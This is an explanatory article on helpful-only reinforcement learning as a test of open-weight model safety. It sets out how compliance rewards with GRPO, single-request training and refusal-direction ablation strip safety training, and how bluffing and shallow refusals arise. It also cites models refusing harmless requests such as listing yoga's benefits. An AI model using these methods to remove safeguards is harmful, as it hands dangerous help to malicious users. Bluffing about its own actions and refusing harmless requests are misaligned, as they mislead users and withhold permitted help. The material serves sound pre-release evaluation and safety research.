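# Helpful-only reinforcement learning as a test of open-weight model safety

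## Open weights, refusals and helpful-only models

Helpful-only reinforcement learning trains a language model to stop refusing requests. A developer starts with a model that declines dangerous requests and rewards it each time it complies, which produces a version that tries to answer everything. Companies do this to their own models before release to learn what a malicious user could get by doing the same afterwards. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters.

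### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The numbers that determine those probabilities are the model's parameters, or weights. In August 2025, the American company OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they fill 60.8 gibibytes, and the model runs on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as an ordinary laptop has. A model's knowledge and its tendency to refuse requests are both stored in its weights. There is no separate list of banned subjects for a program to check before the model answers.

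Developers set the weights in stages, starting with pretraining, in which they repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. For gpt-oss, this took trillions of tokens, with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge, and 2.1 million processor-hours for the larger model. OpenAI first filtered some harmful material out of the text, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. A freshly pretrained model is still awkward to use, because it may follow a question with more questions of the same kind instead of an answer.

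In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects conversations in which an assistant responds well and trains the model to predict those responses, one token at a time as in pretraining but on far less text. If some of those responses refuse to help with a weapon, the model learns to imitate the refusals too.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response, a scoring procedure gives it a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The method only requires a way to tell which responses are better, so nobody has to write an ideal answer. The score may come from a person, from a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. The algorithm works the same way whether the scorer rewards caution or compliance, and helpful-only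 training depends on this.

After pretraining, safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. It can use worked examples, rewards or both. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, a method in which the model learns to reason about a written safety policy before it replies. OpenAI wanted the models to refuse a wide range of content, such as illicit advice, even when users tried to talk them out of it. Testers usually report the result as a refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. Safety training changes what a model knows much less than how it responds. Casper and colleagues write that researchers find it hard to remove or substantially alter knowledge a model has already absorbed.

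### Jailbreaks and changes to the weights

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story. It doesn't change the weights, so the model still refuses when someone asks plainly, and the attacker has to use the jailbreak again in every new conversation. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also watch for the prompt, block it, and train the next version to resist it.

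Changes to a model's weights are permanent. Someone who has the file can train the model further, or edit the numbers directly, and save the result as a new model. The new model complies with plain requests from whoever runs it, and the person who modified it can share copies. Open and closed models are both vulnerable to jailbreaks, but Casper and colleagues single out this kind of modification, which they call tampering, as a defining difficulty for open weights. Some closed models can be tampered with too, because companies let customers fine-tune them through a paid service, and several of the attacks that the survey cites used such services. The company still holds the weights, however, and can close the customer's account.

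Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make them harder to remove. This difficulty, called tamper resistance, is how much data, computing power and skill it takes to undo a safeguard by changing the weights.

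### What a developer gives up on release

Much of a closed model's protection lies outside its weights. Anthropic sells its strongest model under two names, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations with a beneficial use in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version lists the protections against chemical and biological misuse. They include classifiers (separate programs that screen conversations in real time), controls on who gets an exemption, bounties for reporting weaknesses, rapid response to new jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights.

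Few of these safeguards still work once a model's weights are published. A developer can ship a filter alongside an open-weight model, but as Casper and colleagues observe, a user who has the model can trivially switch the filter off. A company that serves a model over the internet can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its terms of use. Once the model runs on other people's machines, the company can't see what they ask, and researchers struggle even to estimate how far the model has spread. Many parties, often in several countries, also tend to alter an open model's weights and pass them on, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for a harm.

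Open-weight models are also harder to recall than hosted ones. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. On the day it released the gpt-oss models, OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune them to get past refusals or to optimise directly for harm, and that it would have no means of adding protections or revoking access.

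The same freedom provides most of the benefits of open weights. Researchers outside the large companies can study a model properly only if they can examine and modify its internals. DeepSeek R1, for example, let independent researchers study safety in a model close to the best of its time. The best open-weight models are also highly capable. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that they are only six to twelve months behind the best closed models.

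### Where helpful-only models come from

Helpful-only models came out of early work at Anthropic on making an assistant both useful and safe, before anyone used them to test open weights. Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two sets of human judgements for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), mostly with models of 52 billion parameters. In one task, paid workers asked a model for help with ordinary writing, questions or plans, saw two responses at each turn, and picked the better one. In the other, known as red-teaming, they deliberately tried to provoke the model into something harmful, such as toxic language or help in planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response.

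Bai and colleagues trained preference models on these comparisons. A preference model scores each response, and the gap between two scores indicates how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other. They then used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. They trained some assistants on the helpfulness judgements alone and others on both sets of judgements. The first group are helpful-only models in the sense used here.

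Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted so strongly that a preference model trained mainly to judge one did much worse than chance when the researchers tested it on the other. Given two replies to a would-be bank robber, a model trained only on helpfulness gives a higher score to the one with the better plan. A model trained only on harmlessness favours safe replies that leave the user's actual need unmet. Preference models trained on a mixture of the two datasets learned to judge both qualities, and larger models did this better and depended less on the exact proportions. After reinforcement learning, the helpful-only assistants were far easier to red-team, while those trained on both datasets were very helpful and much less harmful.

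A helpful-only model can comply with harmful requests without having a preference for harm. Training did not reward these assistants for being dangerous. They learned to be useful in response to requests, including harmful ones.

Two further results in the same paper bear on what happens when a developer uses the process to remove refusals instead. First, small models lost some performance on standard language tests after this training, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when given no worked examples, and equally well when given some. Rewarding a large model for how it answers therefore need not reduce its abilities, although the researchers were adding harmlessness rather than removing it. Second, for much of the training, the gain in reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities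 have moved from where they began. Under a square-root rule, half of the gain comes in the first quarter of the divergence. If rewards for compliance follow a similar curve, a model could lose many of its refusals while changing fairly little in other respects.

Later that year, Anthropic used helpful-only models as a starting point for training safe ones. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), it first trained assistants by reinforcement learning on helpfulness judgements only, then trained them to be harmless.

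### Helpful-only models as a measuring instrument

Laboratories now also use helpful-only versions of new models to test, before release, whether the models could help someone build a weapon or run a large deception. Refusals make these tests unreliable, because a model that can answer but refuses gets the same score as one that can't answer. Bringing out a model's full ability in a test is called elicitation, and removing refusals is one of the first steps.

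Anthropic describes the practice in its system card of September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, again two configurations of one model. A system card is the report on safety and abilities that a company publishes with a release. Anthropic says that a "helpful-only" version also exists during training. It has no safeguards, whereas Mythos still refuses malicious coding requests. The company needed this version for biology because refusals can lead expert red-teaming, trials with human participants and some automated tests to understate the model's ability. Several of the published scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. On a test of practical virology knowledge it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. The biologists on the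 expert panel, who generally worked with the helpful-only snapshot, rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time.

The helpful-only model still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic does not think this changed its conclusions. The panel also found order-of-magnitude errors and doses that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic saw some of these faults in other versions too, but suspects they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only one. If so, removing the refusals may have reduced the model's quality somewhat, and the test would understate what a better-made version could do.

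Influence campaigns are the other main use. In its July 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version remained well short of being able to run such a campaign on its own, while the fully trained model refused to take part. The refusal alone would not have shown whether the model had that ability. By September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern about harmful manipulation. The company classed that result as inconclusive because the test appears to have hit its ceiling and the people being influenced were simulated.

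Outside testers work in the same way. SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI, tested OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several configurations, including an unreleased "railfree" one with no biological safeguards in the model or around it. One test measures whether an AI agent can get past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. The model refused every request with production safeguards on, while the railfree version refused none and scored 69.8%.

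A third configuration, the most instructive for open weights, switched off the outside classifiers but kept whatever refusals the model itself had learned. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request on this test in this configuration. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio received refused 2.1%. After the testers reported this, OpenAI sent an updated version that refused all of them. Ability barely changed in comparison; the railfree version of the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 72.8%. A refusal rate can apparently fall from 100% to almost nothing and climb back within weeks, with little change in the model's underlying ability.

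### The problem for open-weight models

For a closed model, the production figures describe what most users will get, and the railfree figure describes capabilities held back by several safeguards. Publishing the weights removes the safeguards outside the model and leaves only its refusals, which anyone with the file can try to train away. Testing the released model as it stands is still worthwhile, since many people will run it unmodified. But a high refusal rate gives little information about what someone trying to modify the model could get from it, and a low score on a dangerous task may only mean that the model refused.

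OpenAI accepted this reasoning for gpt-oss. It holds that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", and before publishing the weights it fine-tuned its own model as an attacker might. But a company's helpful-only model is one team's attempt, made with one method and a fixed amount of effort, while attackers will have other methods and as much time as they like. If they can train the refusals out, it is unclear how much a test on the day of release can show about the model they will end up with.

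## How rewarding compliance trains refusals away

A developer or an attacker can train refusals out of a model using reinforcement learning with a compliance reward, a score that is high when the model answers an unsafe request and low when it refuses. Most published studies of this method use the algorithm group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to improve mathematical reasoning.

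### From one request to one update

Each round of training starts with an unsafe request, which the model answers several times. The answers differ because the model picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it computes. Often only the wording differs, but sometimes the model refuses in one attempt and helps in the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, twenty times each and at several levels of randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew a mixture of refusals, partial help and full compliance.

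A grader, usually a second language model, then gives every answer a reward. GRPO compares the rewards within the group and calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group are spread. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that every token in an answer becomes more likely in the same context if the answer's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Larger advantages produce larger adjustments, although most versions limit how far a single update can go, and many add a KL penalty, which penalises drift from the model's starting behaviour. The updated model then answers the next request.

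Suppose the model gives eight answers, of which two comply (reward 1) and six refuse (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each compliant answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each refusal gets −0.58. The update makes the two compliant answers more likely and the six refusals less likely.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantages depend only on the share of answers that comply. *SPPO* (2026), a paper on training models for long reasoning tasks, shows that if a share *p* of the answers earns the reward, each of those gets an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and each of the others gets −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For a group of eight, the advantages are as follows.

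| Compliant answers out of eight | Advantage of each compliant answer | Advantage of each refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer outcome in a group gets the larger weight. Early in training, the algorithm therefore strongly reinforces a lone compliant answer, and late in training it discourages a lone refusal just as strongly. *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) proves that the squared advantages add up to the same total in every group with mixed rewards. By that measure, a group with one compliant answer and seven refusals provides as much training signal as an evenly split group.

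### When every answer is a refusal

The main obstacle to this kind of training is a request that the model refuses in all eight answers, as in the first row of the table. Every reward then equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about compliance from that request. This training can therefore only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows sometimes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats groups with nothing to reward as the central difficulty in training for reasoning too.

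How often a group is wasted depends on how often the model complies before training. If each answer has a 1% chance of complying, all eight are refusals with probability 0.99⁸, or 92.3%, so only 7.7% of groups contain a compliant answer. If the chance is 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups do. Sha and colleagues calculate that a 5% success rate gives mixed rewards in 33.7% of groups of eight, and a 50% rate in 99.2%. Some waste is normal even when nobody has tried to obstruct the training. When Sha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on randomly chosen maths problems, 38% of the groups in the first ten steps had identical rewards.

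For a plainly dangerous request, 1% may be too high. In Larsen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 5.9% of its answers and partly in another 10.9%. But the 112 requests about copyrighted text had a compliance rate of 45.9%, which alone would account for nearly all of the full compliance. The model refused nearly all requests about self-harm. Training a model like this starts with very little compliance to reward on the subjects that most worry safety researchers.

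One compliant answer is enough to start the process. Sampling eight answers to each of 64 requests gives 512 answers. If each has a 1% chance of complying, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%, and on average about five of the 64 groups will contain a compliant answer to reward. The process speeds up as compliance rises, because a model that complies 5% of the time produces groups with both refusals and compliant answers more than four times as often as one that complies 1% of the time. A grader that gives partial credit also helps, since partial answers are more common than full ones.

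Compliance learned on one request also carries over to others. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) trained models on just eight requests from one category of harm, such as deception or security risks, and then tested them on sixteen categories. Harmfulness averaged about 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5 and was only slightly lower outside the training category. Models trained on privacy requests were the main exception. Compliance can therefore begin with requests the model already sometimes complies with and spread to those it had always refused.

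Some direct evidence suggests that safety training can limit this process. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used GRPO to train eleven chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, rewarding them for satisfying simulated users. Some of these users wanted encouragement to do something that was bad for them. When the models played a therapist to people with problems such as substance abuse, the larger ones seldom learned to encourage the harmful behaviour. The researchers then repeated the training with two models of about 7 billion parameters that had been pretrained but not safety-trained. Both learned to encourage harm about as much as the smallest chat models did, while safety-trained models of the same size learned to do so little or not at all.

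Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that safety training filters what a model explores, because a safety-trained model so rarely suggests anything harmful that the algorithm seldom has a harmful suggestion to reward. This protection did not always last. A chat model with 4 billion parameters showed no increase in harmful advice during the first half of training, but its harmfulness then rose sharply and ended above that of the two smallest models. This rise could not be predicted from its score before training, which was zero, the same as for the larger models in its family. In the other two settings, where the model gave general advice or answered political questions, larger models became more harmful than smaller ones.

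The filter is probably weaker against a compliance reward. In the therapist setting, a model could also please the user in harmless ways, such as asking questions, so the training did not force it towards harm. Under a compliance reward, a model can score well on an unsafe request only by complying. This is an inference, because Eshuijs and colleagues did not reward compliance with dangerous requests.

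*HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) found a milder version of the same obstacle. It measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a modified model answers in a way the grader counts as harmful. For Llama 3, the rate was about 97% whether the model gave few or many answers per request during training. For Qwen3, which the paper describes as strongly aligned, giving more answers per request raised the rate from 84% to 94%. Stronger safety training increased the computation the attack needed but did not prevent it.

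A model could prevent this only by refusing with almost no variation. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) prove in *Token Buncher* that the size of each update has an upper limit proportional to the square root of the model's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its next token is. As entropy approaches zero, so does the update, whatever the reward, and they built a defence on this result. Ordinary safety training leaves much more variation than that, as Larsen's mixed answers show.

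### Requests instead of written answers

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this exploration problem, because the trainer supplies the answers and the model imitates them even if it would never have produced them itself. But somebody has to write the harmful answers or get them from elsewhere, whereas reinforcement learning needs only the requests and a grader. When Liu and colleagues needed harmful answers for a comparison, they generated them with a model that had already lost its refusals.

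A model trained on written answers reproduces some of the writer's knowledge and style, along with any mistakes. When reinforcement learning uses only requests, the content of the answers comes from the model, so a dangerous answer is better evidence of what a developer would be releasing in the weights.

Reinforcement learning also seems to remove refusals more completely than supervised fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues applied both methods to three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the same requests and similar computing power. Reinforcement learning took less than an hour per model. They then tested the models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 dangerous requests. A separate grader judged 6% to 20% of the original models' answers unsafe, compared with 73% to 84% after reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, 30% to 71% were unsafe, depending on the model and how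 hard the researchers trained it.

### Compliance without content

A model trained in this way learns whatever earns a high score. A grader that only checks for phrases such as "I can't help with that" can give high scores to useless answers, such as ones that restate the request in a willing tone. Liu and colleagues trained models by direct preference optimisation, a related method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. These models tended to repeat the harmful request instead of answering it, and their attack success rate was only 42%.

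GRPO can magnify a grader's small errors because it divides by the spread of the rewards. If a grader gives seven refusals a score of 0.10 and an eighth refusal 0.12 because it is longer, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65. It would have got the same advantage for complying while the others refused, because the advantage doesn't depend on the absolute quality of the answers. If the grader consistently gives longer answers higher scores, the model learns to write longer answers.

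Bluffing is a subtler failure that can appear even when the trained model answers harmful requests. Kabir and Tiganj compared versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B before and after reinforcement learning with a compliance reward. The trained models claimed to have carried out actions they could not perform. When asked about things that don't exist, the original Qwen model answered as if they did 61% of the time, and the trained one 99%. For Llama, the rate rose from 16% to 97%. The reward favoured compliance with every request, including those that no model could fulfil.

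This fault came from the reward and was at least partly reversible. In a short period of further training, Kabir and Tiganj rewarded the models for admitting that they could not do something. The rate fell to 79% for Qwen and 2% for Llama, but both models still complied with most harmful requests.

Bluffing also means that a compliance rate overstates how much real help a modified model gives. The trained Qwen model complied with 74% of a pooled set of harmful requests, but only 56% of the requests got a compliant answer that held up when checked. For Llama, the figures were 81% and 66%. The original models' compliant answers held up more often, but those models complied with fewer than a quarter of the requests, and the ones they complied with may have been easier.

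*Fool's Gold* (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter model a defence that makes it produce plausible but wrong answers once someone removes its refusals, then attacked it by rewarding compliance regardless of correctness. In the most intensive attack, the defended model earned an average reward of 0.85, higher than an undefended copy, although more than half of its answers contained a fatal flaw. After the same kind of attack, only 7% to 8% of answers from undefended copies contained one. Rewarding compliance does not seem to cause such a high error rate by itself, but the reward did not reflect the errors in the defended model's answers.

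Prompting attacks raise the same problem. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reports that some jailbreaks reduced a model's accuracy on school-level maths problems by up to 91%, and that a jailbreak's success rate had no apparent connection with the usefulness of the answers. Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy in the same tests. A developer measuring danger therefore needs tasks with checkable answers as well as a count of refusals. Otherwise a badly made helpful-only model could give plausible but wrong answers to a dangerous task, and the developer might conclude that the original model lacked the ability.

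### Sixty-four requests

Liu and colleagues published the first systematic study of this attack in October 2025. They trained five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 64 harmful requests, without example answers. The requests came from a public benchmark and covered sixteen categories of harm. All the models had been through dedicated safety training except one, which DeepSeek had trained to reason. They tested the models on 820 other requests from the HEx-PHI and AdvBench benchmarks. A separate language model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning completely unsafe, counted as a success.

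| Model | HEx-PHI, before | HEx-PHI, after | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.0% | 94.7% | 0.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7% | 96.0% | 5.6% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 33.7% | 93.3% | 24.4% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.0% | 89.7% | 0.8% | 98.5% |

The average attack success rate after training was 96%. The models reached similar rates regardless of where they started, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that safety training changes a model's preferences only at the surface. The trained models treated harmful requests as routine questions and answered without warnings or disclaimers. The number of training requests made little difference, as Llama 3 reached 89% with ten and 98% with 314.

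These figures depend on a language model's judgement of harmfulness, although human raters agreed with it closely in a check. They also measure how unsafe an answer looks, not whether it would work. Kabir and Tiganj later tested two of the same models on 64 requests from the same benchmark and got scores close to the maximum. That supports the result, but they followed Liu and colleagues' scoring method, so the two studies could share some errors.

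Liu and colleagues then tried to reverse the process by giving the highest reward to refusals on the same 64 requests. The attack success rate fell from 29% to 0.4% on the DeepSeek model, which had no dedicated safety training. On a copy of Llama 3 that had already lost its refusals, the rate barely changed, from 96.9% to 96.5%. The training also lowered the Llama copy's score for general usefulness from 7.7 to 2.7 out of 10, and its accuracy on standard tests from 81% to 53%.

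They call this an asymmetry because a small set of requests can destroy safety training but can't rebuild it. The exploration problem may explain part of the failure, because a model that almost never refuses offers few refusals to reward. It can't explain all of it, because the training made the model worse. The result also comes from a single attacked model and a single method of repair. Kabir and Tiganj found that their models could still be prompted to refuse. Adding an instruction to reflect on safety before answering lowered the average harmfulness of Qwen's answers from 5.0 to 1.0, and that of Llama's from 5.0 to 2.7, but an attacker would leave the instruction out. The asymmetry matters mainly to people who receive a modified model and want to make it safe, because anyone who still has the original file can go back to it.

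### One request

Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft reduced the training material to a single request in *GRP-Obliteration* (February 2026). They rewarded compliance in fifteen open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The models came from six families and included both ordinary chat models and reasoning models. The researchers measured attack success on five safety benchmarks and general ability on six other benchmarks.

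The researchers trained each model once on a larger set of harmful requests and once on a single, fairly mild request that didn't mention violence, illegal activity or explicit content. They scored each method by multiplying its attack success rate by the share of the model's original ability that remained, so that a method could not score well if it wrecked the model. On average, training on the larger set scored 81% and training on the single request scored 79%. Directional ablation, which removes refusals by editing the weights without training, scored 69%.

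OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is the clearest example of how broadly the effect of training on one request can generalize. Sorry-Bench, one of the five safety benchmarks, sorts harmful requests into 44 categories. The released model complied with 13% of the requests overall and with none in 25 categories. After training on the single request, it complied with 93% overall and at least 60% in every category. On three other benchmarks, its attack success rate rose from about zero to between 91% and 96%.

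Training on the single request reached only 46% on StrongREJECT, a benchmark designed to catch empty jailbreaks, in which a model appears to comply but offers little of substance. Training on the larger set raised the figure to 61%, though it did no better than the single request on the other benchmarks. One request was apparently enough to stop most of the refusals, but not to make all of the answers useful. StrongREJECT's requests may also be harder, so empty answers may not explain the whole gap.

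Russinovich and colleagues suspect that training on one request weakens refusals across many categories because it suppresses safety behaviour they all share. Their experiment with an image generator fits this idea. After they trained a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion on sexual requests only, the share of harmful images it produced for such requests rose from 56% to nearly 90%. The effect on violent and disturbing images was smaller and less consistent. They suggest that a language model already has the relevant knowledge and only has to stop refusing, whereas an image generator may first need to learn to depict what its training data left out.

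Two studies got different results on whether a model trained in this way still recognises harm. Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to rate how harmful 100 requests were on a scale of 0 to 9. Its average rating fell from 7.97 before the training to 5.96 afterwards, and 93% of the requests got a lower rating. Kabir and Tiganj asked their models whether harmful requests broke safety rules and called for a refusal. The trained models judged the requests almost as severely as the originals did, but then complied with them. The two teams used different models, rewards and questions, so either result may be specific to its set-up.

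In its public summary of the work, Microsoft says that safety training still meaningfully reduces harmful output in many real deployments. The experiments don't contradict this, but they show that someone can deliberately undo that training with little effort.

All these academic studies used small models. The best evidence that the method also works on a larger one comes from OpenAI. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained a nearly finished version of it with a similar reward. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%.

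## Why abilities survive when refusals go

Compliance training usually does little damage to a model's abilities, even though it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. The fifteen models that Russinovich and colleagues retrained typically scored within a few percent of their original results on general tests. Part of the reason is mathematical and applies to any model trained with a KL penalty. The rest concerns how safety training changes a model internally.

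### The best policy under a KL penalty

A model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible answer to a request. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

where β sets how heavily the trainer charges for drift. This problem has an exact solution:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

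The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the solution as an update of beliefs, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same result and notes that it holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check. The result also holds for a compliance reward.

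Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time, and the grader gives 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. Refusals keep their weight of 0.99 because exp(0) is 1. With β = 1, the complying answers' weight of 0.01 is multiplied by exp(1), or about 2.72, which gives 0.0272. After rescaling, the model complies 2.7% of the time. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the model complies 99.6% of the time.

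| β | Compliance, starting from 1% | Compliance, starting from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 68.8% |

As the penalty weakens, the model shifts fairly sharply from keeping nearly all its refusals to keeping almost none. At β = 0.1, even a model that initially complies once in 10,000 attempts ends up complying most of the time, provided one of those rare answers comes up during training.

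Every complying answer gets the same multiplier, so the odds between any two of them stay the same. If the original model's rare complying answers were correct twice as often as they were wrong, the new model's will be too. The ideal result is close to what someone would get by asking the original model repeatedly and discarding the refusals. Discarding refusals neither adds nor removes knowledge. On a harmless request that the model always answers, all the answers earn the same reward, so the multiplier cancels out and the best policy is the original one.

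### Where the idealisation fails

Real graders reward some complying answers more than others. Russinovich and colleagues, for example, gave higher rewards to more detailed answers. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the probability of an answer with reward 1.0, relative to one with reward 0.8, by exp(2), or about 7.4, so it also changes which complying answers the model prefers. The formula also fits the bluffing that Kabir and Tiganj observed. If the grader treats an honest "I can't do that" as a refusal, training makes honest admissions less likely along with refusals.

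Training also rarely reaches the optimum. Trainers stop early, GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, and some versions leave out the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the objective doesn't discourage drift from the starting model, and the best policy is whichever one earns the highest reward.

The formula's most serious gap is that it treats each request as a separate problem, whereas a model computes all its answers from one set of weights. Taken literally, the formula implies that training on one request changes only the answers to that request. But after training on a single request, gpt-oss-20b began to comply with requests in all 44 categories of a benchmark. Something inside the model must connect those categories without affecting most other behaviour.

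### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied where safety training changes a model's output by comparing chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their pretrained versions. Using 330 harmful requests with ready-made harmful answers, they measured how far the two versions' predictions diverged at each token of the answer. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would have.

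Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first few words of its answer. The Llama chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests it was tested on. When the researchers started the pretrained Llama model's answers with a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording, although it had never had any safety training. When they instead supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time.

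According to Qi and colleagues, the way developers train models gives them little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. The example answers that people write for training don't start to explain a crime and then break off. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never gets far enough into a harmful answer for the trainer to penalise it.

Shallow changes are quick to undo. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. When they repeated the attack with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens, the rate reached only 4.6%. Someone attacking an open-weight model would leave out the penalty, but the experiment is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning attacks work largely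 by changing the first few words of the model's answers.

These were small models from 2023 and early 2024, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallowness as a known property of current safety training. It proposes a method that moves most of the change into an assessment the model makes before it answers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn at various points in a harmful answer, and found that the model's internal state there indicated harm more clearly the further the answer had gone. A model can apparently detect that it is writing something harmful and still continue, so the shallowness is in how safety training affects what the model writes.

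### From one direction to several

A model processes text in successive stages called layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers often find that a single direction in this space tracks a concept, such as whether a text is positive or negative in tone.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a direction for refusal in the activations of each of 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared the models' activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then tested whether the difference controlled behaviour. Erasing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for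 example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

Erasing one direction out of thousands left most abilities intact. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school-level maths problems, down from 91.2%. Russinovich and colleagues suspect that refusals on many subjects share a mechanism, and that training on one request can weaken it. A single direction would be consistent with this.

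Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and cautioned that they did not know what the direction meant. It might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Refusal may also not depend on that direction alone. In their tests, the altered Llama 2 70B complied with 62.9% of the requests in one benchmark without its standard safety instructions, but with only 4.4% when the instructions were included.

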